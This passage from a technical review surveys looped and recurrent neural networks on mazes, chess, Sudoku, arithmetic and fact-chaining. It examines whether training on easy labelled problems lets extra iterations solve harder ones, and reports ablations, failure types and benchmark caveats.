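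A further test supports the explanation of why recall works. The researchers ran networks for 50 iterations on one maze, then replaced the latent state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in 97% to 100% of cases, while networks without recall solved none. This is expected if the fixed point depends on the problem.

Networks that solved somewhat harder problems sometimes failed on much harder ones. In a preliminary experiment with a different loss, which penalised long running times, the networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes.

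### Chess

Of the three tasks, chess most closely resembles the supervision problem. The board stays the same size, and the difficulty ratings reflect how hard the puzzles are for people, because the chess site Lichess rates each puzzle according to which players solve it. Longer iteration helped less on chess than on the other two tasks.

The best loop solved 94% of unseen puzzles from the easy range and 83% of the next 100,000, which were harder. Running past the training depth added very little accuracy on the harder puzzles. The loop with recall alone peaked at iteration 29, just inside its training depth of 30, while the loop with both changes peaked at iteration 57 and scored 0.6 points more. The main benefit of combining the changes was that accuracy held steady in long runs, whereas the other loops declined seriously after about 70 iterations.

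On still harder puzzles, Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling but did not explain it. The 2021 paper suggests one possibility, that a puzzle's rating may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs. Some puzzles may need an unfamiliar idea rather than more steps.

Later work has not removed the ceiling. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) redesigned the loop to make it more stable but seemed to meet the same limit. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) used a different loop and reached 84.3%. Its experiments also weaken the case for looping on chess, because the 2022 loop's lead over a feed-forward network fell from more than 21 points to 6. The feed-forward network in *NeuralSolver* scored 77.0%, compared with 61.2% for the one in the 2022 paper, while the 2022 loop scored 83.0% when rerun.

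By 2026 the effect had almost disappeared in Labovich's transformers. The best looped model solved 78% of new puzzles from the easy range, nearly twice its score on the harder ones.

### New tasks and unreliable runs

Esteves and colleagues extended the experiments to tasks that require a single decision, such as which way to step in a maze or how to move the paddle in a simplified game of Pong. The earlier networks produced an answer the same size as the problem, such as a map with a route drawn on it. The new block is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps and what it overwrites. It has input recall but is not trained with the progressive loss.

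The networks were trained on images at most 20 pixels wide and tested on images about 128 pixels wide. The new network was correct every time on all four tasks. The 2022 network, adapted to give a single decision, scored between 64% and 97%. Each score comes from the network's best iteration. Using the best iteration should matter less for the new network, because it showed no overthinking on the older tasks.

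One of the tasks, DoorKey, also shows that accuracy on single decisions can be misleading. In it, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. On the large images, the adapted 2022 network chose the right action 97% of the time. Over a whole episode, though, its mistakes accumulated, and it earned only about a quarter of an expert program's reward, compared with 98% for the new network.

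Bear and colleagues trained a network on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Training used no labelled solutions and rewarded shorter trips. They trained the network on 15 cities with 45 iterations and tested it on 30 cities with 120 iterations. When distances were the same in both directions, its trips on 30 cities had an average length of 6.0, compared with 15.0 for a random trip and 3.5 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. The network still worked on the larger problems but did worse relative to the nearest-city rule, with trips 72% longer than the rule's on 30 cities, compared with 40% longer on 15.

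Attempts to repeat the 2022 results found large differences between training runs. Esteves and colleagues trained the 2022 network ten times and got an average of 91% on 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. When they redrew the mazes with thinner walls and paths, the average was 43%. (The 2022 averages left out runs with less than 99% accuracy on the training problems, including about half of the chess runs.)

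Bear and colleagues trained a much narrower version of the 2022 network on prefix sums, with 32 values per position in the latent state instead of 400. Only 2 of 30 runs exceeded 90% on 512-digit strings. They then constrained the block so that each iteration brings any two states closer together, which guarantees a single fixed point for each problem. With this constraint and several smaller changes, 28 of 30 runs passed 90%. On mazes, though, networks of this type often learned trivial solutions from 9×9 examples, which were too easy to teach the procedure that harder mazes need, so the researchers had to train them on 17×17 mazes instead.

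A person with only easy labels can discard runs that fail on easy problems, but some runs that solve the easy problems do poorly on harder ones. One of Labovich's designs solved every unseen 32-digit string in all ten runs. On 512-digit strings the same runs averaged 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the easy results could not be used to tell which runs would do well.

Looped models can still overthink, even with input recall. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, tested a small looped transformer on very hard Sudokus. Its accuracy peaked at 62% and fell to 58% when it ran four times as long. Their design, which learns how much of each update to accept, reached 91% over the same run and was still improving. The training and test puzzles were equally hard, so the experiment tested whether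 models can run longer without losing accuracy, but not whether they generalize from easy puzzles to hard ones.

### How far the evidence reaches

The puzzle experiments show that training on easy labelled examples can produce a procedure that also solves much harder problems. A network trained only on 32-digit strings solved strings sixteen times as long, but it needed extra iterations to do so.

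Hard labels still influenced the design. Bansal and colleagues chose the width and training depth of their prefix-sum network after checking how well different settings did on 512-digit strings. They needed the answers to those strings to make that comparison and to measure how much recall helped.

Computers also produced all the answers. A short program calculates prefix sums, a maze generator supplies the route, and a chess engine finds the best move. For the new decision tasks, Esteves and colleagues used path-finding programs and scripted players. The labels were therefore as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, and contained none of the systematic mistakes that people make. The experiments test whether iteration can extend good supervision to harder problems, but they don't test human supervision.

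The architectures also suited the tasks. A convolutional network applies the same local rule everywhere and passes information between neighbours, which is a natural way to solve a maze or a prefix sum. A standard transformer isn't restricted in this way. When Labovich used a common method of encoding positions, the transformers failed on longer strings, so the final version let each position attend only to a window of five. Local processing may also have drawbacks, and Bear and colleagues suggest it may explain their network's poor performance on round trips. For an unsolved problem, researchers may not know which restriction to build in.

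The larger problems were harder in only some respects. Longer strings and bigger mazes increase both the size of the input and the length of the computation, which Viakhirev and colleagues tested separately. Neither the small mazes nor the large test mazes had loops, so a network could solve them by filling in dead ends, the method Knutson and colleagues later found.

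## Experiments that show where and why longer iteration fails

Viakhirev and colleagues built tasks in which the input stays the same size and only the number of steps grows, to separate longer computation from larger input. They also removed parts of a looped model one at a time and measured how its latent state moved, which helps explain why extra iterations help some models and hurt others.

### Harder problems of the same size

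| Task | Training problems | Harder test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a 9×9 Sudoku | 20%, 35% or 50% of cells blank | Up to 70% blank |
| Mark every point that a source can reach in a network of 16 points | Farthest point 2 or 3 links away | 5, 8 or 12 links away |
| Add two 32-digit binary numbers | Longest run of carries is 2 or 4 | 8, 16 or 28 |

Adding 0111 and 0001, for example, produces three carries in a row. A method that works column by column needs one step for each carry.

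Training used 800 examples at each level of difficulty and 16 iterations, and the tests used 3, 16, 32, 64 and 128 iterations. The researchers' own model uses input recall and passes information only between related parts of the problem, such as Sudoku cells in the same row, column or box. Its training also penalises movement of the state at the end of a run. They compared it with a generic loop and with seven existing architectures, which they rebuilt at a similar size and trained on the same data. The seven included the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped network from 2025, and the designs from *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) and *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026).

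The table gives percentage accuracy on the easiest level not used in training, first at 16 iterations and then at the best depth up to 128. "Failed" means a model scored below 30% even on the training levels.

| Model | Sudoku | Reachability | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19 → 34 | 92 → 92 | 13 → 17 |
| Full model without the penalty | 1 → 3 | 97 → 97 | 14 → 15 |
| Generic loop | Failed | Failed | 11 → 12 |
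| TRM design | 14 → 21 | 55 → 56 | 80 → 82 |
| Universal Transformer design | 0 → 0 | 28 → 28 | 66 → 72 |
| Equilibrium Reasoner design | 1 → 1 | 88 → 89 | 12 → 12 |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner design | 0 → 1 | 20 → 20 | 27 → 28 |
| Deep equilibrium design | 0 → 0 | Failed | 19 → 47 |

Most models learned the training levels of at least one task almost perfectly, so the low scores mainly reflect failures to generalise. No design was best on every task. The full model led on Sudoku but did badly on carries, where the TRM design did well. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the TRM's attention can carry out the column-by-column method, while their own model's local connections cannot. The results for the rebuilt versions do not measure what each design can do with its original training data and settings.

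### A penalty for moving at the end

The penalty is called the terminal fixed-point objective. It adds one term to the ordinary training loss:

w × ‖z(T) − z(T−1)‖

The new loss term is the distance the state moves in the last training iteration, multiplied by a weight w, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. It requires no labels. A state can give correct labels at iteration 16 whether it has stopped moving or is only passing through the right region. In the earlier example of a number that falls by 0.1 per iteration, the ordinary loss would not penalize the movement at iteration 16, but the new term would.

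Removing the penalty cut best accuracy on the harder Sudoku puzzles from 34% to 3%. On reachability, peak accuracy stayed high, at 97%, but accuracy on at least one level then dropped 37 points by iteration 128, whereas the full model's accuracy did not drop.

To see what had changed, the researchers estimated how quickly two nearly identical states converge or diverge as the block repeats. On Sudoku, the gap between the states shrank by about 6% per iteration with the penalty and grew by about 11% without it. Growth of 11% is easy to overlook at the training depth of 16 iterations, where it multiplies a small gap by only about five. If the rate continued for 128 iterations, the gap would grow by a factor of several hundred thousand.

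The clearest result came from adding only the penalty to the generic loop. The loop's accuracy on runs of eight carries rose from 12% to 88%, and running it for too long no longer reduced accuracy, where before it had done so by up to 91 points.

Applying the penalty to the latent state matters. A control experiment instead penalised changes in the answer and left the state free to change. The resulting model solved none of the harder Sudokus. On reachability, it reached 91% to 95% accuracy, then lost almost all of it on at least one level as it kept iterating.

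The weight also has to suit the task. For the generic loop on carries, a weight of 0.005 was enough to prevent damage from long runs, but accuracy on harder sums stayed low until the weight was about 0.02. On Sudoku, a weight of 1 gave perfect accuracy in training and zero accuracy on the harder puzzles. At that weight the state settled very fast, perhaps too fast for a long computation. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the best target is the slowest rate at which the state still settles.

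The penalty did not work for every design. On carries and reachability, it made the state settle in all 40 runs of the Universal Transformer and Fixed-Point Reasoner designs. On carries, this greatly reduced the harm from iterating for longer, but accuracy on harder sums rose for one design (28% to 49%) and fell for the other (72% to 54%). The Equilibrium Reasoner design, as rebuilt, already contained a similar penalty, which training failed to reduce. Removing it helped, and accuracy then rose with more iterations, from 68% at the training depth to 100% on carries and from 14% to 34% on Sudoku.

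### Four ways to fail

Each of the four criteria for useful depth rules out a different way a model can appear to reason without doing so. If accuracy on hard problems is the same at every depth, the model may have seen enough similar examples. If the right answer is present after one iteration, later iterations are only refining a guess. The other two criteria cover a state that can take longer to settle on hard problems without ending at the right answer, and a model that can find the right answer but change it to a wrong one in later iterations.

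The full model passed all four on Sudoku. It solved no puzzles on the first unseen difficulty level after 3 iterations, 19% after 16 and 34% in longer runs. Its answer stopped changing after an average of 2.8 iterations on the easiest level and 19.6 on the hardest. The correct digits rose steadily in its internal ranking of candidates, and its state settled. But it solved only 11% of puzzles on the hardest level.

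Viakhirev and colleagues sort the failures into four types.

| Failure | Movement of the latent state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stops almost at once, whatever the problem | Full model without the extra input recall: 29% on Sudoku training levels, 0% on harder ones |
| Marginal | Keeps wandering, neither settling nor escaping | Universal Transformer design on carries: some runs fell from 95% at iteration 32 to 5% at 128 |
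| Drift | Moves steadily away | Full model without the penalty |
| Settled but wrong | Comes to rest at a wrong answer | Full model without links along rows, columns and boxes: 0% even on easy Sudokus |

The model in the last example settled more strongly than any other Sudoku model in the study. It shows how much the full model's success depends on its designers having built in which cells constrain one another. For a problem that nobody understands well, designers might not know what to build in.

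Settling predicted safety under longer iteration much better than it predicted accuracy. In an earlier set of 164 competent runs, none of the 17 that settled lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when iterated for longer, while 30% of the marginal runs and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points. The difference in safety held in a statistical test that grouped related runs, but the link between settling and higher accuracy on hard problems did not. Seventeen runs is also a small number to base a rule on.

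### How much of the gain came from extra depth

The rise from 12% to 88% suggests that the penalty improved what the loop learned. This is easy-to-hard generalization, since training contained no run longer than four carries. It is weaker evidence for depth extrapolation, because a run of eight carries needs eight steps and the model had trained with sixteen iterations, so the test did not require it to compute for longer than it had in training.

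Viakhirev and colleagues ran a stricter test by training with only eight iterations. Across 25 training runs, average accuracy was 59% on sums with eight consecutive carries, 6% with sixteen and 2% with twenty-eight. One model in a first batch of five had scored 88% on sixteen carries, which might have looked like a breakthrough without further runs. The settling models remained stable when iterated for longer, but their answers to the harder sums were still wrong.

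Reachability has the same limitation. Its longest paths have 12 links, so 16 iterations are enough. The flat 92% shows that the model generalised to longer paths and that further iterations did no harm.

This leaves Sudoku as the full model's main evidence for depth extrapolation. The gain was repeatable across about twenty training runs. Fifteen models trained with 32 iterations also improved, from 43% at 32 iterations to 48% at 128. But removing digits from a Sudoku changes the problem as well as lengthening it. Only 6% of puzzles on the first unseen level have a single solution, and the researchers accept any valid completion. If they accepted only the original solution used to make the puzzle, the score would be 6% instead of 34%. Finding any valid grid is partly a different skill from deducing the only one. It is still hard to learn from this training data, as four of the rebuilt designs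 in the table scored 0% or 1% even though any valid completion counted.

### Mazes that differ in more than size

Viakhirev and colleagues held maze size fixed. Knutson and colleagues took two networks that had trained on 9×9 mazes and already worked on larger ones, then changed other properties of the mazes. One was the 2022 network of Bansal and colleagues. The other, by Anil and colleagues, was trained to make its answer independent of the starting state.

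Results on larger mazes of the familiar type confirmed the earlier success. With 3,000 iterations, the first network solved every test maze, including a hundred of size 99×99. The second did nearly as well on mazes up to 59×59, but worse on larger ones. More iterations usually improved accuracy and never reduced it.

A much smaller change, allowing the start to have several open neighbours, caused failures. In all the training mazes, the start was a dead end with exactly one open neighbour. With the change, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for the first network and to 94% for the second. Extra iterations did not fix this, and the failure rate was about the same on small and large mazes. As mentioned earlier, filling in dead ends would have solved the changed mazes.

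One possible remedy is to label a wider variety of easy mazes. The researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, some of which had loops. Overall accuracy jumped even when each wall had only a 1% chance of being opened, especially for the design of Bansal and colleagues. But as the proportion of open walls increased, the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their behaviour no longer resembled any method the researchers could identify. Viakhirev and colleagues also found worse performance on harder puzzles when they added transformed copies of the training Sudokus. Their full model still fitted the training levels, but its accuracy on the first unseen level fell from 34% to 5%.

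The maze networks also show that a loop can work without settling. In tests on a hundred 59×59 mazes, the first network's state ended up alternating between two points on 98 mazes and between two small loops on the other two. The readout still gave the same correct route throughout. The second network always reached a fixed point but made more mistakes on the largest mazes. A rule that stops the first network when its state stops changing would never stop it on most mazes.

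### Why larger and deeper are different

Extra iterations do not make a learned rule work with more positions, which is why models that could handle longer paths in a 16-point network failed on larger networks. The very large mazes had both more positions and longer routes. The convolutional architecture could handle the additional positions because a corridor in an 801×801 maze gives the network much the same input as one in a 9×9 maze. Extra iterations could then carry information along the longer routes.

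*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) trained several looped models only on 9×9 Sudoku puzzles and tested them on larger ones. The paper's own model, which treats all digits alike, filled in 52% of cells correctly on 16×16 grids and 31% on 25×25 grids. Both results are well above chance, but the model did not fully solve any of the larger puzzles.

A loop can also handle larger inputs without its state settling. Viakhirev and colleagues trained their generic loop on additions of 8 and 16 digits, and it did well on longer ones. Its answers stopped changing within about five iterations, while its state kept moving. On prefix sums, a loop with almost identical dynamics scored 100% on a training level at 16 iterations but 65% after running for longer. Measurements of the state's movement could not show which of the two models would lose accuracy when run longer.

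### Tiny recursive models and their benchmark

Some newer systems improve over hundreds or thousands of iterations. Most are based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the TRM. Wang and colleagues introduced the HRM in 2025 with 27 million weights, and Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the TRM later that year with 7 million. Both attracted attention for solving very hard Sudokus that large language models of the time could not.

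Researchers usually compare these systems on Sudoku-Extreme. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the standard version, which has 1,000 training puzzles, 1,000 altered copies of each and 422,786 test puzzles. The copies swap digits or rearrange the grid, so they add no easier or harder puzzles. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) states that the training puzzles are as difficult as the test puzzles. A high score therefore means that a model trained on solutions to hard puzzles can solve new hard puzzles. The supervision proposal is meant for cases where solutions to hard problems are not available for training, so this benchmark does not test it.

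The same is true of Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, all 30×30. Many of these mazes have several shortest routes but only one labelled answer, so a correct route can count as an error. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) also uses Maze-Unique, a version with one possible route, because ambiguous labels can prevent a model from forming a single stable answer.

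Ren and Liu found that training only on very hard puzzles left the HRM unreliable on very easy ones. When given completed Sudokus with just one row or one cell removed, it reached and kept a correct answer on only about 75% of them. Sometimes it solved the puzzle and then changed the solution to a wrong one, and other times it never filled in the single missing digit.

Adding a partly completed copy of each training puzzle eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard test from 55.0% to 59.9%. These easier examples taught the model to leave a finished answer unchanged. But they were made from puzzles whose full solutions were already in the training set, so they supplemented the hard labels rather than replacing them.

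On hard puzzles, the HRM's error often stayed level for many iterations and then dropped to zero in a single iteration. In other cases, the state settled on a wrong answer with few visible conflicts between digits. Ren and Liu interpret this as guessing, with each iteration giving the model another chance to reach a solution.

### From 16 iterations to more than 1,000

Huang and colleagues tried to make correct resting places easier to reach. During training, they started the state at random points and added a little noise to each update. They trained with at most 16 iterations and tested on 2,048 puzzles chosen at random from the Sudoku-Extreme test set:

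| Iterations | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% |
| 64 | 90.9% |
| 256 | 94.6% |
| 1,024 | 96.1% |

The best result, 99.8% on the full test set, used only 64 iterations from each of 128 random starts. The system then chose the run whose state was moving least at the end. With the unmodified TRM, this selection method could do worse than a majority vote among the runs, because states also settled at wrong answers. It became reliable only after the changes to training, which used solved puzzles as hard as those in the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same signal would identify correct answers to puzzles harder than any in training.

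With a limit of 1,024 iterations, a learned stopping rule cut the average to fewer than 59 per puzzle and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A minority of puzzles therefore benefited from the very long runs. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) ran TRMs for 512 steps instead of the usual 16 on 1,000 especially hard test puzzles, and also found that some were solved early and others late.

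Running for much longer does not help every design. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a Sudoku model trained with two loops improved from 83.2% to 91.6% when run with three. Accuracy eventually declined when the model ran for far more loops than in training, perhaps because it had learned to reach its answer within a set number of loops.

InfiLoop, the design by Li and colleagues that learns how much of each update to accept, addresses this decline. Its rule is

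h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) × (z(t) − h(t−1))

Here h is the state that the model keeps, z is the block's new proposal, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, the model almost ignores the proposal. In an ordinary loop γ is always 1, so one bad update can erase earlier progress. In the comparison above where a TRM lost accuracy in long runs, the TRM had lost 19.7% of its completed solutions 36 updates after finding them, while InfiLoop had lost none.

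On average, γ was about 0.40 while InfiLoop was searching and 0.91 at the update that completed a puzzle. The model had learned to give more weight to correct grids, although it received no signal during the run about which grids were correct. Training used 504 layer evaluations (one layer applied once) per puzzle. Accuracy rose from 86.5% at 936 evaluations to 92.4% at 3,744, then only to 92.7% at 24,960. A TRM that the researchers retrained from its published recipe solved 83.7% of puzzles at the greatest depth, so not every TRM gets much worse in long runs.

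Movahedi and colleagues built a model that stops when an iteration changes its state by less than a set proportion, and takes smaller steps if the state begins to oscillate. It solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% of Maze-Hard. In *Thinking with Looped Flows*, Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined a loop with gradual removal of noise from a draft answer, and accuracy rose when they divided the process into more steps. These results, too, come from training and test puzzles of the same kind.

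One experiment by Movahedi and colleagues did test harder problems. The task resembles following five cups through a series of swaps. They trained their model on sequences of 32 moves and tested it on sequences of 128. It was correct 98.1% of the time on one version and 98.8% on the other, and it used more iterations on longer sequences. The model stopped by its own rule, so nobody had to choose the depth by looking at the correct answers.

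The longer sequences were also larger inputs, and input size again affected the scores. An ordinary TRM scored 45.8% on the first version, while a TRM with a small convolutional layer added scored 91.4%.

### Which gains came on harder problems

| Experiment | Training problems | Test problems | Harder than training? | Result of longer iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viakhirev and colleagues, Sudoku | Up to 50% blank | More than 50% blank | Yes | 19% → 34% |
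| Viakhirev and colleagues, reachability | 2 or 3 links | 5 links | Yes | No change from 92% |
| Viakhirev and colleagues, carries, trained with 8 iterations | Short runs | Runs of 16 | Yes | 6% on average |
| Knutson and colleagues, larger mazes | 9×9 | Up to 99×99 | Yes, and larger | One network solved all |
| Knutson and colleagues, mazes with loops | No loops | Loops | Yes, in a new way | No gain after 30 iterations |
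| Movahedi and colleagues, sequences of moves | 32 moves | 128 moves | Yes, and larger | 98% to 99% |
| Movahedi and colleagues, Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku-Extreme | No | Rose, then levelled off |
| HRM and TRM, Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku-Extreme | No | Varied between models |
| Huang and colleagues, Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku-Extreme | No | 84.3% → 96.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku-Extreme | No | 86.5% → 92.7% |
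| Suleymanzade and colleagues, Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku-Extreme | No | Rose |

The same-difficulty results are still useful to the proposal because they show that a loop can run for dozens of times its training depth without losing accuracy, and that some problems need the extra iterations. They don't test whether a model trained on easy labelled examples can solve harder problems.

Models trained on easier Sudoku puzzles have so far done much worse on harder ones than models trained on hard puzzles. Labovich's best loop and the full model of Viakhirev and colleagues each solved only about a third of the harder puzzles, while the best systems trained on hard puzzles solve more than 90% of new ones. The datasets, models and amounts of training differ, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much hard labels help.

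## Longer iteration in transformers and language models

Unlike a maze or a Sudoku, which contains everything needed to solve it, a question in ordinary language often depends on facts that the model has to recall. To name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his wife. Ordinary transformers tend to retrieve the first fact in their early layers and the second in later ones. If training has stored the second fact only in the early layers, the later layers can't use it. A looped transformer reuses the same layers at every iteration, so it can retrieve any fact stored in them at any step.

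### Chaining facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. One experiment used 40,000 single facts and 273,600 questions that each joined two of them. The models saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never as part of a training question. Neither a four-layer nor an eight-layer transformer learned to combine these held-back facts, but a model that ran the same four layers twice did, long after it had memorised its training questions.

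A hard question may depend on a fact that no labelled question uses. This experiment suggests that a looped model can still use such a fact, as long as its training text states it.

Another experiment gave models a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and they had to name the entity at the end of the chain. The researchers trained models on chains of up to 12 facts and tested them on chains of up to 24. With more iterations than in training, a model with a training depth of six handled chains of 14 facts. One with a training depth of eight handled 19, as did one whose training depth varied at random between two and eight. In a related experiment, models did poorly on longer chains at their training depth, and those with a training depth of four or less gained nothing from running longer. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not generalise to longer chains at all.

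These gains are depth extrapolation, because the models solved the longer chains only when they ran past their training depth. Kohli and colleagues tracked how far the correct answer's score was ahead of its nearest rival's. In every model, this lead grew with more iterations, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, which needed the most iterations, so a smaller decline could make their answers wrong. Input recall, which had worked well on mazes, did not stop the decline, but varying the training depth slowed it.

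An earlier version of the experiment seemed far more successful, with models trained on chains of up to 40 facts doing well on chains of 80, but those models had learned to ignore most of the chain. To find out how they reached their answers, the researchers took a chain of 60 facts and replaced the model's internal state at one position at a time with a state from a different question. Replacements near the end of the chain affected the answer most. In that dataset, the last few relations almost determined the answer, just as a chain ending in "the planet on which that person was born" has the same answer whatever comes before it.

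The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that different starting points always led to different answers, and got the more modest results above. The shortcut had given correct answers even on the longest chains, so labels for those chains would not have exposed it. Rising accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence of longer reasoning unless the problems require every step.

### From graphs to sentences

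In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) used one looped transformer design on three tasks that gave the network progressively less help finding the relevant information.

| Task | Training problems | Training iterations | Accuracy on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a path joins two points | 1 to 5 links | 5 to 8 | 100% at 8 links, chance at 10 |
| Evaluate nested true-or-false expressions | 1 to 8 levels | 4 to 16 | Over 90% at 14 levels |
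| Check a family relation stated across shuffled sentences | 2 to 5 relations | 1 to 12 | At least 66% at 6 and 7 relations, close to chance at 9 |

Guessing would score 50% on all three. On the path task, the network can pass information only between linked points, so each iteration covers one link. On the family task, the network has to find the next relevant sentence among shuffled facts and distractors. Chen suggests that an error at any step usually makes the result wrong. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a chain of five steps would succeed 77% of the time and a chain of nine 63%. More iterations can't help much if individual steps are unreliable, and on the family task accuracy stayed flat between 16 and 20 iterations.

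Most of the successes in the table did not require the model to run for longer than in training. A path of eight links needs eight iterations, the maximum used in training. On the nested expressions, an ordinary transformer with over six times as many weights scored 97% on the harder problems, compared with 95% for the looped model, so the looped model needed fewer weights but did not generalize further. The clearest case of depth extrapolation was a wider network on the path task, which scored 84% on paths of ten links. These paths need at least ten iterations, two more than the network ever ran in training.

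That result disappeared when Chen trained the network to produce the correct answer after every iteration instead of only after the last. Accuracy on ten-link paths fell to 51%. After a single iteration, this version scored 65% on 12-link paths, although no information could yet have crossed more than one link. It had probably learned to guess from clues such as how densely connected the graph was. Requiring an answer before the network could have computed it rewarded guessing, which interfered with the longer procedure. The way training uses correct labels can therefore determine whether a model generalises.

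### Liar chains

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, moved closer to ordinary language models. They started from Ouro, a model already pretrained with loops, added a small number of trainable weights, and trained the model with eight loops. SanSi chooses between listed options without writing any text.

One of their tests uses chains of statements about honesty. For instance, if Omar is honest, Bert says Omar is honest, and Ben calls Bert a liar, then Ben isn't honest, because Bert told the truth. Each question also contains irrelevant statements. SanSi trained on chains of up to eight steps. After one loop, it scored at least 75% at every length up to three steps. After two loops it did so up to six steps, and after four loops up to eleven. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, its accuracy rose from 49.9% after one loop, which is no better than guessing, to 72.6% after eight. An ordinary model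 with three times as many weights scored 50.0% after the same training, and 51.5% after four times as much training.

In a second test, SanSi had to identify who held an object after a series of swaps between five people. It could track two swaps after one loop and nine swaps after eight loops. It scored 63.7% on series of 9 to 16 swaps, compared with 20% for guessing.

Reaching eleven steps after four loops is easy-to-hard generalization, but four loops is only half the number used in training. Running SanSi for more than eight loops did not help on either task. On a general test of 10,027 questions, accuracy fell from 72.0% at eight loops to 70.1% at sixteen. A version trained with four loops began to get worse after the fourth.

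This ceiling may matter less for supervision, because training with more loops doesn't require labels for hard problems, which people can't supply. SanSi's training used eight loops on chains short enough for two or four loops to handle, which left spare capacity for longer chains. A developer could do the same on a larger scale by training on easy problems with as many loops as the hard ones are likely to need. This would take more computation and make training more likely to become unstable. The developer would also have to estimate in advance how many loops the hard problems need.

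SanSi was also trained to give the correct answer after every loop. This raised its final accuracy on the general test by about one point, even though the same practice did much harm on Chen's path task. The results are compatible because many everyday questions, unlike those about long paths, can be answered reasonably well after one loop.

### Sixty steps without settling

The strongest extrapolation far past the training depth comes from a task without language. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained looped transformers to imitate Rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates a row of 0s and 1s. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1, but not if both conditions are true. For example, 00010000 becomes 00111000 and then 01100100. The rule is chaotic, so a single wrong cell soon makes much of the row wrong.

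Each iteration of the loop had to perform one update on a row of 64 cells. Training used 1 to 12 updates, with only the final row as a label. At test time, the model had to predict the row after 60 updates. The input stayed the same size, so the model could succeed only by running the loop for all 60 iterations.

| Model | Rows exactly right after 60 updates | Last depth with at least 95% right | Iterations to halve a small error |
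|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0% | 18 to 31 | 39 |
| Loop with input recall | 0% | 19 to 25 | 32 |
| Plain loop with decay | 99.6% | 60 or more | 6 |
| LSTM-UT | 99.7% | 60 or more | 4 |

LSTM-UT adds a separate memory with LSTM-style gates. But the third row of the table shows that a much simpler change is enough. A plain loop adds an update Δ(z) to its old state. The version with decay first shrinks the old state by a tenth:

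z(t+1) = 0.9 × z(t) + Δ(z(t))

An error that the update leaves alone then shrinks by 10% per iteration and halves in about seven iterations, close to the measured six. In the plain loop, nothing removes such an error automatically. The state must keep changing on this task, so errors have to fade while the computation continues. A loop can therefore be stable without its state settling as it did in the puzzle experiments.

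Decay works less well than gating when the model needs to remember. In another test, models had to keep updating the row and then reproduce an earlier one. At the longest range, the plain loop recalled 53.8% of rows exactly and the version with decay 53.7%, while LSTM-UT, which uses gates, recalled 67.6%. A fixed decay treats errors and useful information alike, whereas a gate can keep some things and drop others. Reasoning in language probably requires the model to do both, since an early fact may matter many steps later.

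Kavuncu and Hafez used a few labels from beyond the training range to choose which version of each model to test. They saved several versions during training and picked the one with the highest accuracy after 15 updates. Rule 30 is also simpler than most reasoning in that a single local rule covers every step and the question states how many steps to take.

### Huginn

Huginn-3.5B showed that a loop can work in a general language model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it from scratch on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. It has three parts:

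e = P(x)

s(0) = random numbers

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

The prelude P has two layers and converts the text x into vectors e. The core R has four layers and repeats r times, receiving e again at each iteration (input recall). The coda C has two layers and converts the final state into probabilities p for the next token. The model stores eight layers, but at 32 iterations a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

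During training, the model ran its core for a random number of iterations on each piece of text, so that the core would work at many depths. Most of the numbers were below the average, but a few were much higher. To save memory, backpropagation covered only the last eight iterations.

The table gives percentage accuracy at different numbers of iterations. Guessing would score 25% on each of these tests.

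| Test | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

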